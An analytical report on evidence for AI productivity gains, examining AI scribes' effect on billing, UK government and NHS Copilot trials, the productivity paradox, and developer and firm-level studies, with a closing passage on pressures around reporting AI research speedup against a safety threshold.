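American insurers pay for office visits on a scale of up to five levels and pay more for complex visits. A scribe records more of what happened, so the same visit may qualify for a higher level. Advisory Board (2026) adds that scribes often suggest billing codes that doctors might have left out.

Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* examined insurance claims from six health systems that had announced their use of scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, visits shifted consistently towards higher-paying billing levels, according to TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement*. Many other things could have affected billing over those seven years, so this doesn't show that scribes caused the shift. Axios reports that health care providers and others in a working group at the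 Peterson Health Technology Institute agreed that billing had become more intensive and that good data for 2025 were still missing.

The higher bills may be fair. Healthcare Innovation's *What's the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?* points out that doctors may be recording work they used to leave out. The Wisconsin team found some support for this, because professional coders gave AI-drafted notes a higher score (6.87 out of 10) than human ones (5.94) for how well the diagnosis codes matched the documentation. But a correct diagnosis code does not show whether a visit deserved a higher payment.

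A thousand clinicians who each bring in an extra $167 a month would add $2 million a year to a hospital's revenue, and insurers, patients and taxpayers would pay it whether or not the bills are fair. Patients get something in return when the money pays for additional visits, but when it pays more for the same visit, the hospital's business case improves and the country saves nothing. Electronic records had already created this problem for Medicare. The revenue figures would not transfer to the NHS, because it doesn't pay GPs a higher fee for a more complex visit.

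One Wisconsin saving is easier to defend because it is cash-releasing. As doctors moved to the AI scribe, the number using remote human scribes fell from 250 to 35, and spending on them fell by $4.4 million. At the prices in the NIHCM interview, licences for the system's 556 users would cost $2.0 million to $3.3 million a year, so the change would pay for itself if the $4.4 million is an annual figure. Hospitals that never employed human scribes cannot make this saving.

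### Minutes that doctors do not keep

Hospitals can also recover the cost by asking doctors to see more patients. Cooper reported that some clinicians were already adding patients to their schedules, and Microsoft advertises that emergency doctors at the Ottawa Hospital see an average of two more patients per shift. Seeing more patients may be the most valuable benefit of scribes for people waiting for an appointment.

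A benefits report counts some minutes twice if it adds the value of extra visits to the full value of the time saved, because the visits would use some of that time. Adopters in the JAMA comparison saw about 28 patients a week before they had the scribe. At half an hour each, that is 14 scheduled hours, so a saving of about two minutes per scheduled hour comes to about 28 minutes a week. An extra 0.49 visits a week would take up about 15 of those minutes, and the report would count those 15 twice.

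The case that scribes reduce doctors' strain depends on the same minutes. Doctors at UCSF and in the JAMA comparison did not have to see more patients in return for using a scribe. Adler-Milstein and colleagues warn that asking doctors for more visits could cancel the gains in well-being, especially for those who feel faster but have saved no time. A hospital that adds patients to pay for its licences cannot rely on well-being results from hospitals that did not add them, and would have to survey its own doctors again after the schedule changed.

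## Microsoft Copilot in the British government and the NHS

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams, Excel and PowerPoint that does dozens of jobs. A user types a request, the software searches the emails and documents the user has permission to open, and a language model drafts a reply, summarises a meeting or finds a file. Several British government departments and the NHS have tried it since 2024, and their estimates of the time it saves range from about 12 to 43 minutes a day. Differences in the work their staff do may explain some of the spread, but much of it comes from who answered the questions and how the evaluators counted the time saved.

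### The civil service's 26 minutes

The Government Digital Service, which runs the government's shared digital work, organised a trial of Copilot with 20,000 staff in 12 public bodies from September to December 2024. Near the end, it asked them how much time Copilot saved them on an average day, in bands from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". According to the service's report, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), 7,115 people replied. The analysts used the midpoint of each band except the top one, which they counted as 60 minutes, and calculated an average saving of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year.

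Counting the top band as 60 minutes was cautious, since everyone in it reported saving more. But everyone who answered the survey had a licence, and respondents used Copilot more than licence holders in general. Only 2% of respondents had not used it at all, while usage data showed that about 20% of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. If those inactive people saved nothing, the average across all licence holders falls from 26 minutes to about 21, even if every reply was accurate.

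The Government Digital Service warned readers to consider self-reported savings alongside research on how reliable such figures are. Microsoft's *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly two weeks* was less careful, reporting that Copilot "saved users" 26 minutes a day, the equivalent of giving 1,130 people a full year back every year. That total assumes that all 20,000 participants saved 13 days each. A note at the end says the average covers "the full cohort of 20,000 individuals", although almost two-thirds of them had not replied. Microsoft's *What happens when you give 20,000 people Copilot* more accurately calls the trial a "user perception study".

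The study measured perceptions, and these were very favourable. Of those who replied, 82% said they would not want to go back to working without Copilot. Staff with dyslexia and dyspraxia said emails had become much easier to write, a benefit hardly reflected in the average number of minutes saved.

### The same pilot, one task at a time

The Department for Business and Trade had 1,000 of the licences, so its staff were using the same product in the same months, and it ran its own evaluation. According to *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), volunteers received about 70% of the department's licences, and a random sample of staff, balanced by grade and directorate, received the rest. In November the department asked licence holders to keep a diary for a week, recording how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it.

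Time saved = estimated time without Copilot − time taken with Copilot

The analysts then made a correction that was not possible in the larger survey. If the user had thrown the output away, or had done the task only because Copilot was there, the analysts counted all the time taken as lost. Suppose someone saves 30 minutes on each of two reports, then spends 20 minutes making a picture that nobody uses. The corrected saving is 40 minutes, but a person asked at the end of the week would probably remember saving an hour.

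TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK* gives the average savings as 1.3 hours for drafting a document, 0.8 for summarising research and 0.7 for meeting notes. Participants recorded 114, 45 and 234 of these tasks, respectively, in their diaries. The savings total about 350 hours for the week, or roughly 14 minutes per working day for each of the 300 or so participants. Copilot saved less time on other tasks, and none on making slides, generating images or scheduling meetings.

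To check the diaries, researchers also watched six Copilot users and five non-users carry out set tasks. Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost* reports that the Copilot users made slides more than seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse and needed correcting. Eleven people are too few to estimate the time saved reliably, but the exercise was still worth doing because a diary shows when someone stopped work but not how good the result was.

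The department "did not find evidence that time savings have led to improved productivity", and the trade press put that sentence in its headlines. The finding is weak evidence for or against a productivity gain, because nobody measured the department's output. Colleagues without Copilot had noticed no improvement, but only six people took part in the department's focus group of non-users, and they could easily have missed a saving of 14 minutes a day. The department classed the design as "evidence-without-a-counterfactual". *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report* (Thomas and Woolgar, 2025) reported that work on value for money was continuing.

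The department had come close to running a randomised trial, because it had already drawn about 300 names at random to receive licences. If it had drawn another 300 to go without and sent both groups the same questions, it could have compared them with little more work than a second mailing.

### Asking people who did not have it

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and pensions, did survey non-users. Between October 2024 and March 2025, it gave Copilot licences to 3,549 head-office staff, mostly volunteers and people nominated by colleagues. *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (DWP, 2026) compares 1,716 of them with 2,535 staff of similar grades and business areas who had no licence. Both groups reported how long they spent each day on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information.

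DWP's headline saving is 19 minutes a day, but two features of the calculation make it hard to use. One is the adjustment for differences between the groups. The unadjusted gap was 10 minutes, and it stayed between 10 and 12 when the analysts allowed for grade, age, gender, job and health. It jumped to 19 when they also allowed for interest in AI. DWP's explanation is that enthusiasts spend longer on these tasks anyway, perhaps because they like to refine an email, so the unadjusted comparison hides some of the time Copilot saved them. That may be right, but DWP measured interest after people had used the tool, and someone who enjoyed it may remember having been keen from the start. DWP acknowledges the problem, and nearly half of its estimate depends on this adjustment.

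The 19 minutes is also an average over the eight tasks. The separate estimates range from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 for searching, and add up to 155 minutes. Taken literally, they mean Copilot saved its users about a third of every working day, which is more than most of them claimed when DWP asked directly. More likely, people are bad at dividing their day into eight parts. The comparison is decent evidence that users felt they spent less time on routine work, but its estimate of how much less is unreliable.

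The timing of the survey may also have encouraged generous answers. DWP sent it out in February and asked how much respondents wanted their licences extended beyond the end of March, and 77% were "extremely interested". DWP lists the desire to keep Copilot as a possible source of bias. It also fixed its analysis plan before collecting any data and described the study's limitations in detail. Copilot users scored 0.56 points higher than non-users on a seven-point scale of job satisfaction.

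HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, allocated 3,000 Copilot licences at random across its roles instead of relying on volunteers, according to Collab365 Spaces' *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*. HMRC then adjusted the time savings staff reported to account for uneven use and for satisfied users being more likely to answer surveys. The adjusted saving was 2–3% of the working week, or about 60 minutes, which is 12 minutes a day. The estimate still relies on what staff said, not on measurements of their work, but it describes the average employee rather than the most enthusiastic.

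| Trial | Licences | Who received them | Comparison group | Saving per person per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 public bodies | 20,000 | Staff chosen across departments | None | 26 minutes |
| Business and Trade | 1,000 | 70% volunteers, 30% random | Five people in observed tasks | About 14 minutes, from three kinds of task |
| DWP | 3,549 | Volunteers and nominees | 2,535 non-users | 19 minutes, averaged over eight tasks |
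| HMRC | 3,000 | Random allocation | Not used for the estimate, which rests on users' reports | 12 minutes |

Four trials are too few to establish a rule, but the evaluators who did most to correct for enthusiasm reported the lowest figure. By October 2025, before accounts of the randomised trial appeared, HMRC had bought 32,000 licences and planned to have 50,000 in 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *HMRC rolls out Microsoft Copilot AI*.

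These trials all used versions of Copilot from 2024 or 2025. Language models have improved a great deal since, so today's savings may be larger. There is no reason to expect the errors in people's estimates of their own time to shrink at the same rate.

### Forty-three minutes and 400,000 hours

The largest claim came from an NHS trial with more than 30,000 staff at 90 organisations, whose results the health department announced on 21 October 2025. The UK government's *Major NHS AI trial delivers unprecedented time and cost savings* puts the potential saving at 43 minutes or more per person per day, "5 weeks of time per person annually", and up to 400,000 hours a month from a full roll-out. It also estimates that the NHS could save millions of pounds a month, "based on 100,000 users".

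If the 100,000 users apply to the hours as well, the figures don't fit together. Assuming 20 working days a month:

100,000 users × 43 minutes × 20 days = 1.43 million hours a month

400,000 hours ÷ (100,000 users × 20 days) = 12 minutes a day

But the government gave the figure of 100,000 users only for the money saved, and gave no number of users for the hours. Its breakdown of the hours lists 83,333 a month from note-taking in meetings, 271,000 from summarising emails and 13,200 from a source it does not name, about 367,500 in all. It also gives monthly totals of one million online meetings and 10.3 million emails. Saving five minutes on each of one million meetings comes to 83,333 hours, and the email figure implies a saving of about a minute and a half per message. Most of the total therefore seems to come from multiplying counts of NHS activity by an assumed saving, and the trial's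 43 minutes may not have been used.

The two numbers are therefore estimates made in different ways, not a plain contradiction, but the government printed them side by side without giving the basis of either. Readers naturally assumed that one followed from the other. Computer Weekly's *NHS could save millions of hours a year using AI, pilot shows* reported that 43 minutes a day across the country "equates to 400,000 hours per month". At 43 minutes a day, saving 400,000 hours a month would take only about 28,000 people, roughly the number in the trial and far fewer than in a full roll-out.

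The five-week figure is also too high, because 43 minutes a day adds up to five working weeks only if a person works every weekday of the year. With holidays taken into account, the total is a little over four weeks. The Government Digital Service allowed for holidays when it converted 26 minutes a day into 13 days a year.

### Where the 43 minutes came from

Darren Hardman, who runs Microsoft in Britain, spoke at the time of "a reported 43 minutes", and Digital Health's *Major NHS trial of AI-powered productivity tool delivers cost savings* noted that participants had estimated the savings themselves. Office Watch's *Copilot Saves “43 Minutes a Day”?*, which relays coverage of a freedom of information request by the magazine Private Eye, reports that the figure came from case studies nominated by the participating organisations, and that the source document puts their number at 86 in one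 passage and 69 in another. The consultancy Accenture, a large Microsoft partner that helps organisations introduce Copilot, wrote the document.

On this account, the 43-minute figure is an average of successes that 90 organisations chose to put forward. Those successes can show other hospitals what the tool can do, but their average cannot stand for all 30,000 people. Suppose 100 staff try Copilot, and ten of them save 43 minutes a day while the other 90 save 8 minutes. Case studies of the ten would give an average of 43 minutes, but the average for all 100 would be 11.5.

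The document also contained lower figures of 33 minutes a day and 4 hours a month. Four hours a month is 12 minutes a working day, the same as HMRC's estimate, and for 100,000 users it comes to 400,000 hours. The government's total may instead have come from this figure. If so, the government used the document's highest figure for each person and its lowest for the NHS total in the same announcement. Office Watch is an outspoken critic of Microsoft's marketing and reports the story second-hand, so the details deserve some caution. Confirming them would require the full document, including the number of people behind each figure. Neither NHS England nor Microsoft appears to have replied in public.

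### The number in the 2026 purchase

In June 2026 NHS England announced that it would give Copilot to 505,000 clinicians and support staff. In *500,000 NHS staff to get new artificial intelligence tools*, it still wrote that Copilot "could" save staff 43 minutes a day, which it now also expressed as two days a month. Microsoft (2026) dropped the "could" and wrote that the trial "found that using Copilot saved users 43 minutes on administration per day". In under eight months, and with no new data, an estimate from nominated case studies had become a finding about users in general.

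The Next Web's *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff* put the contract at about £120 million and reported that nobody had published the method behind the 43 minutes or independently verified the figure. It also reported an internal NHS England estimate that the saving could free the equivalent of 3,600 full-time posts for patient care. If 505,000 people each saved 43 minutes of a 7.5-hour day, they would free about 48,000 posts. NHS England may have prudently assumed that only some of the time would reach patients, but its estimate would then amount to about three minutes per licence per day, compared with the 43 minutes presented to the public.

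The purchase may still be good value. £120 million is about £240 for each licence. If that paid for a single year, and an hour of staff time is worth the £30 used in earlier examples, a licence would cover its price by saving about two minutes of useful work a day. HMRC's 12 minutes would be more than enough, even if staff wasted most of it. HMRC's figure would have supported the business case, so NHS England gained little by using the larger one, and it now has a target it is unlikely to reach.

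The NHS cannot expect time saved with Copilot to free up money, although in October 2025 the government described the expected gains as "cost savings that would be spent on directly improving patient care". Time that a ward clerk saves on email is a non-cash-releasing benefit. In DWP's trial, 89% of those who saved time used it for other work tasks, which may be valuable but does not release cash.

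Errors could also offset some of Copilot's value. Digital Health's *NHSE to roll out Microsoft AI assistant to 505,000 NHS staff* (2026) lists letters, discharge planning and rotas among the assistant's tasks. Staff at the Department for Business and Trade reported that Copilot sometimes invented things and that users checked its output inconsistently. An invented detail that would be embarrassing in a briefing could hurt someone in a discharge plan. The NHS announcements do not include a count of mistakes.

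### The government's own standards

The government's main guidance on evaluation is the *Magenta Book*, and the Evaluation Task Force, a joint unit of the Cabinet Office and the Treasury, advises departments on putting evaluation into practice. DWP thanks the task force for its guidance, and its evaluation clearly shows the influence of that kind of advice. DWP wrote down in the summer of 2024 how it expected Copilot to produce benefits, chose its tests before it had results, and found a comparison group, but these steps could not make up for the lack of a baseline.

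The Cabinet Office's more recent *Test, Learn and Grow Playbook* (October 2026) is less demanding. It asks teams to write a test plan, choose methods, measure success, and use what they learn to decide whether to continue, change the idea, pause or stop. It was published too late to apply to any of these trials and is not specific to AI, but it is still a useful check on the NHS trial. To support a decision against the rollout, the trial had to be able to produce a bad result, which a call for case studies from participating organisations cannot do. The Treasury's *Green Book* asks for a comparison with business as usual, and the NHS has published none.

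### What a staggered rollout could have shown

NHS England could have obtained that comparison by staggering the rollout, as in the stepped-wedge trials that researchers once proposed for NHS computer systems. It controlled the order of the rollout, since it allocated licences centrally by headcount, starting at around 2,000 per organisation (Quartz, 2026). It planned to reach 200,000 people first, so more than 300,000 had to wait in any case.

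A randomised comparison would have needed few extra steps. NHS England could have paired organisations of similar size and type and drawn lots to decide which in each pair got licences first. It could have recorded the same measures in all of them, such as how long hospital letters take to reach GPs, from several months before the first group got licences until the second group did. Staff would then not have had to estimate how many minutes they saved, which doctors using AI scribes did poorly.

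A small time saving can be hard to detect in a large organisation's total output. Suppose 200 organisations take part in a trial, half of them start using Copilot before the rest, and changes in their output typically differ by 5 percentage points for unrelated reasons. The comparison could then reliably detect an effect of about 2%. A saving of 12 minutes is 2.7% of a 7.5-hour day, but the 505,000 licences cover only about a third of the health service's 1.5 million staff, so total output would rise by 0.9% at most and the evaluators would probably miss it. They would have to measure work that licence holders do, such as typing letters or answering complaints. The 43 minutes that the government claimed would raise total output by about 3% if staff put it all to use, which is large enough to test with figures that hospitals already collect.

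Organisations with more applicants than licences could also have drawn lots among their own staff, as HMRC did, and compared winners with losers. This gives a clearer answer because everyone in one group has the tool and nobody in the other does. But staff without licences still receive work that colleagues produced with Copilot, such as minutes, so the comparison understates its effect. Drawing lots between whole organisations avoids most of this problem.

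One reasonable objection is that all NHS staff already had a free chatbot version of Copilot, so the comparison would have shown only what the paid version adds, though that is what the £120 million was for. Another is that a short wait favours a disappointing result, because people need time to learn. Digital Health gave October 2026 as the date for reaching all 505,000 staff, which left about four months, while The Next Web reported a full year. The longer schedule would have allowed a much fairer test without delaying anyone who was not already in the queue.

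If NHS England met the October date, it can no longer assign Copilot to organisations at random. It could still compare organisations that switched Copilot on early with those that switched it on late, as the Health Foundation did with the OPTICA discharge tool. This comparison would be less reliable, because the keenest hospitals may have started first, and it is possible only if NHS England recorded when each organisation started.

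## The productivity paradox, from computers to AI

The *productivity paradox* is the repeated finding that heavy investment in computing is hard to see in productivity statistics. The American economist Robert Solow wrote in 1987 that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Companies had spent heavily on computers, yet US output per hour had grown by only about 1.5% a year since 1973, roughly half the rate of the 1950s and 1960s.

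The paradox matters to anyone evaluating AI because it offers a respectable reason to discount a disappointing result. A manager whose new system shows no gain can argue, sometimes correctly, that the gains will come later, as they did with computers after years without any.

### Four explanations

Erik Brynjolfsson, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out four possible explanations for the paradox in a 1993 article, *The Productivity Paradox of Information Technology*. One is *mismeasurement*, in which the gains are real but statisticians fail to count them. A cash machine reduces the number of cheques a bank handles, so if statisticians measure the bank's output in cheques, the machine makes the bank look less productive, even if customers like it.

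In the *time lags* explanation, gains arrive late because staff have to learn the system and managers have to reorganise work around it. A company that compares costs and benefits after one year may record a loss on a purchase that pays off in the fifth.

*Redistribution* means that a computer helps one firm at another's expense. If a firm uses better market data to take customers from a rival, its own figures improve while the industry's output stays the same. AI scribes may have a similar effect when they help a hospital charge insurers more for the same visit.

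If the explanation is *mismanagement*, computers bring no gain because managers buy them to keep up with rivals, use them badly and do not check the results.

These explanations call for different decisions. A buyer should improve its measures if the problem is mismeasurement, wait if it is a lag, and stop spending if it is mismanagement. Redistribution can justify a purchase for one hospital but not for the government that funds all of them. In the first few years, all four can produce the same lack of measured improvement, and the people responsible for a system have an obvious reason to prefer some explanations to others.

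The gains from computers turned out to be real. In 1996 Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt analysed 367 large American firms and found that computers had contributed substantially to output between 1987 and 1991, when Solow's remark was new. US output per hour then rose by nearly 3% a year from 1995 to 2004. The Federal Reserve economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel attributed about two-thirds of the late-1990s acceleration to information technology, while others gave more credit to better management in a few industries, such as retail. After 2004 growth fell back to about 1.5% a year, although firms kept buying computers.

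### The J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson combined mismeasurement and time lags in a single model, *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A technology such as computing or AI pays off only when a firm also invests in training, data and new procedures. Accountants record the wages of the people who do this work, but mostly record nothing for what they build:

True output = measured output + unmeasured investment

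Suppose a firm with 100 staff produces $10 million of goods a year. It takes ten of them off their usual work for a year to redesign its procedures around new software. Measured output falls to $9 million, so measured productivity drops by 10%, although the ten staff have built new procedures worth $1 million. The following year they return to their jobs and the new procedures raise output to $10.8 million. Measured productivity rises by 20%, but the real improvement on the starting point is 8%. On a graph, the dip and the rise look like a J.

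The model therefore predicts that official figures understate productivity growth while firms are investing and overstate it when the investment pays off. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that the level of US *total factor productivity* (output relative to labour and capital together) was 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 once they counted the hidden investment that accompanied computer hardware and software.

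The difficult step is valuing an investment that nobody recorded. The three economists inferred its value from the stock market by estimating how much more investors would pay for a firm's computing capital than the equipment had cost. This is reasonable if investors judge the future well. In a boom, however, share prices may reflect the same optimism as the business case, and the method would then count that optimism as investment.

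The early dip in productivity also occurs in firms that never recover from it. A hospital that retrains its staff for a system it later abandons records the same early costs as one that goes on to benefit. An early loss can precede a later gain, as the J-curve shows, but it is not evidence that the gain will come.

Spencer Jones and three RAND colleagues applied the paradox to American health care in a 2012 *New England Journal of Medicine* article, *Unraveling the IT Productivity Paradox*. They attributed the earlier paradox to mismeasurement, mismanagement and software that people found hard to use, and argued that health care could learn from all three. Mismeasurement is a particular risk in medicine. For example, if a patient gets a test result online and skips an appointment, a clinic that measures output in visits will record lower productivity.

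The article was a fair warning against abandoning electronic records over poor early results. But RAND's later defence of its savings forecast used a similar argument, and the systems had no detectable effect on hospitals' spending per patient even after nearly all hospitals had them. The analogy could explain why savings had not appeared by 2012, but it did not establish a date by which they should.

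### Developers who felt faster

Programming is a good place to test AI's effect on individual tasks, because programmers adopted the tools early and their work leaves a detailed record. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests advanced AI models, ran a randomised trial from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI.

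*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) summarises the results. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but it increased their time by 19%. Afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts were even further off, predicting savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

The slowdown has a wide confidence interval, from 2% to 39%, and it applies to developers who knew their own code so well that checking and correcting the AI's work took more time than the AI saved. The finding about their beliefs is more general, since the doctors using AI scribes in San Francisco also misjudged their individual savings. People can also underestimate their gains. In an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, freelancers built a simple web server 56% faster with the tool but estimated their gain at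 about 35%.

METR (2026) repeated its experiment from August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part in the first trial finished tasks 18% faster with AI (confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower). The 47 new recruits were 4% faster (from 15% faster to 9% slower). Neither result is statistically significant, but METR thinks the true gains were probably larger.

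The reason is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, although METR attributed this partly to its cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves one hour on each of five tasks and five hours on each of the others, or 30% overall. If the developer submits only the five tasks on which AI helps least, the measured saving will be 10%. Enthusiasts probably inflated the estimate in the surveys of Copilot users by being more likely to reply, and probably lowered the estimate in this trial by staying away.

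A survey avoids that problem but reintroduces the others. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported increase in the *value* of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Someone who uses AI to build a data display in an hour instead of two days may report an enormous time saving even if the project hardly needed the display.

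Even the value figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. Seven people answered at least two questions by saying that AI had multiplied the value of their work by ten or more. METR could inspect the public output of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the change. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may also lean towards people with notable experiences to report.

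METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave developers no choice of task. Participants had eight hours to make the same piece of software run faster, using one of two Anthropic models assigned at random, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compares two AI models on one task, so it does not show how much time either saves over working without AI. But it shows how quickly the tools are improving, and why the slowdown of early 2025 is a poor guide to AI in late 2026.

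### From faster tasks to finished work

Some workplaces have measured clear gains. Lobentanzer cites a field study of 5,172 customer-support agents in which an AI assistant that suggested replies raised productivity by an average of 15%. Less experienced agents gained most, while the most experienced gained little and sometimes gave slightly worse service. The assistant also helped more with relatively rare problems, which even good agents have little practice with.

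Customer support is unusually easy to evaluate because a company already logs when each problem starts, when someone resolves it and often what the customer thought. A resolved complaint is also the finished product, so time saved on it can go straight to the next customer.

Software is different because someone has to check the code, combine it with the rest of the product and release it. In field experiments, developers with GitHub Copilot submitted 12.9% to 21.8% more sets of changes for review each week at Microsoft and 7.5% to 8.7% more at Accenture. Those submissions are a proxy for useful software.

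Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed the work further. They used records from a company that helps firms monitor their engineering teams, covering 718 firms and about 300 million events between January 2021 and March 2026. By comparing firms that adopted AI at different times with firms that had not yet done so, they estimated the effect of simple coding assistants and of *agents*, which carry out longer tasks with less supervision:

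| Measure | Effect of assistants | Effect of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Saved changes to code | +9% | +20% |
| Submissions for review | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Finished tasks and projects | Small rise (not significant) | Small rise (not significant) |

Agents created a bottleneck at review. Reviewers took longer, left more comments and sent back a larger share of the changes. Chen and Stratton also checked whether firms were finishing the same number of tasks but taking on harder ones, and found no sign of this.

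The agents may still have increased finished output. The estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%, but a gain of 5% or even 10% would fit the data, and many firms would welcome it. A firm that reported the 30% as its productivity gain, however, would be claiming two and a half times the largest gain the data allow.

### Company and national figures

Surveys of firms give less favourable results than surveys of users. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, August 2026) found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, a share that had not grown. AI may still have helped the other 63%, because many companies cannot trace a small saving through their accounts, and competition may pass the benefit to customers in lower prices. A reported profit effect can also come from redistribution, as when a hospital raises its bills.

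A larger academic survey, *Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Ivan Yotzov, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, covered almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80% said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. They have no logs to consult, but their answers differ greatly from those of workers who believe they are twice as productive with AI.

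Payroll and tax records don't rely on workers' memory, but they measure pay and jobs, not output. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations to official records. Users of AI chatbots reported saving about 3% of their working time, but the study found no significant effect on earnings or hours. Employers might have kept the gains, so this is weaker evidence about productivity than about wages. The study also predates the spread of AI agents.

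Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers since late 2022. They used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. If firms needed fewer juniors to do the same work, that would be a productivity gain, though a painful one for the juniors. Higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring in technology may also have contributed to the fall. Chen and Stratton could attribute no significant change in employment to AI, and their estimates for agents rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in firms' total staff. A sharp fall among young workers in a few occupations could fit within that limit.

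National figures have improved, but economists disagree about why. In February 2026 Brynjolfsson estimated in the *Financial Times* that US productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, almost twice the average of the previous decade, and suggested that the economy was starting to climb the J-curve. He made the estimate before the official figures for the year were complete. Output per hour also rises when firms stop hiring but keep selling, and building data centres adds to output whether or not anybody uses AI well. Under the J-curve model, official figures exaggerate growth in the years when earlier investment pays off.

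Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made the best-known low forecast in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). It rests on a short multiplication:

Productivity gain over ten years = share of the economy's tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu estimated that AI would affect 4.6% of tasks and save 14.4% on each, which gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over a decade, too small to notice. Both inputs came from studies of much weaker systems than those of 2026. If AI affected three times as many tasks and saved twice as much on each, the gain would be about 4% over the decade, or 0.4 percentage points a year.

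Suppose 40% of workers use AI, it saves them 5% of their hours, and they put half of that time to use. National productivity would rise by 1%. Spread over three years, that is a third of a percentage point a year, which would be hard to see in a series that often moves by more than a full point from one year to the next. National statistics can confirm a transformation of the economy, but they cannot show whether a hospital's AI assistant was worth its price, so they are the wrong evidence for an official to cite for or against it.

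### When waiting becomes an excuse

The argument that gains take time has strong historical precedent. The economic historian Paul David pointed out in 1990 that American factories gained little from electricity at first, because owners replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and left everything else in place. Productivity surged in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations opened, once owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor. With computers, national growth accelerated about eight years after Solow's remark.

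These examples come from technologies that succeeded, so they do not show how often a disappointing technology eventually brings benefits. It is also harder to claim a forty-year delay for a tool that its sellers say saves time from the first week. Many of the NHS AI Lab's tools helped with a single task, and the Lab's evaluators found that these tools had shorter routes to impact than electronic records.

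Evaluators have collected little of the evidence that could show whether AI's productivity gains are delayed or absent. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias et al., 2025) reviewed 84 papers on evaluating AI agents. Technical measures, such as the share of tasks completed, appeared in 83% of them and economic measures in 30%. Only 5% measured anything over time, although testing a claim that gains will grow requires at least two measurements taken some time apart.

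A defender of the lag argument can make it testable by naming, in advance, what should appear and when. These are reasonable tests for the evidence above:

| Where | What should appear if the gains are only late | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Software firms using agents | Review times fall back, and finished projects rise compared with firms that adopted later | End of 2027 |
| Firms in general | Productivity rises by about the 1.4% that executives expect | Early 2029 |
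| The US economy | Growth stays well above 1.5% a year, with the largest gains in industries that use AI most | End of 2030 |

The first date gives most firms at least two years with agents, and the executives chose the second. The last gives AI eight years from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, as long as computers took to show gains after Solow's remark. The dates are debatable, and a missed date would not prove AI useless. But delay alone could no longer explain the missing gains, and redistribution and mismanagement would need investigating.

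A more serious objection is that the technology keeps changing. If a firm's 2025 tool shows no gain by 2027, a supplier can truthfully reply that nobody uses that tool any more. But if that reply were always valid, no result would ever count. Chen and Stratton's method partly solves this problem, because they can rerun the same comparison on the same kind of records whenever firms adopt a new tool. A hospital could do the same by keeping its baseline and outcome measures fixed while the software changes.

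### Pressure to report a low number

In the cases so far, the people under pressure have wanted a large benefit. Companies that develop AI may not welcome a large speed-up in their own research, because AI that helps to build its successors could advance faster than anyone can check it for safety. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this risk. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company crosses it when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to its research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Crossing the threshold could bring extra safety duties.

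In the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR also read a private version. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. But in that version Anthropic also considered it plausible that the overall speedup had exceeded a factor of two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

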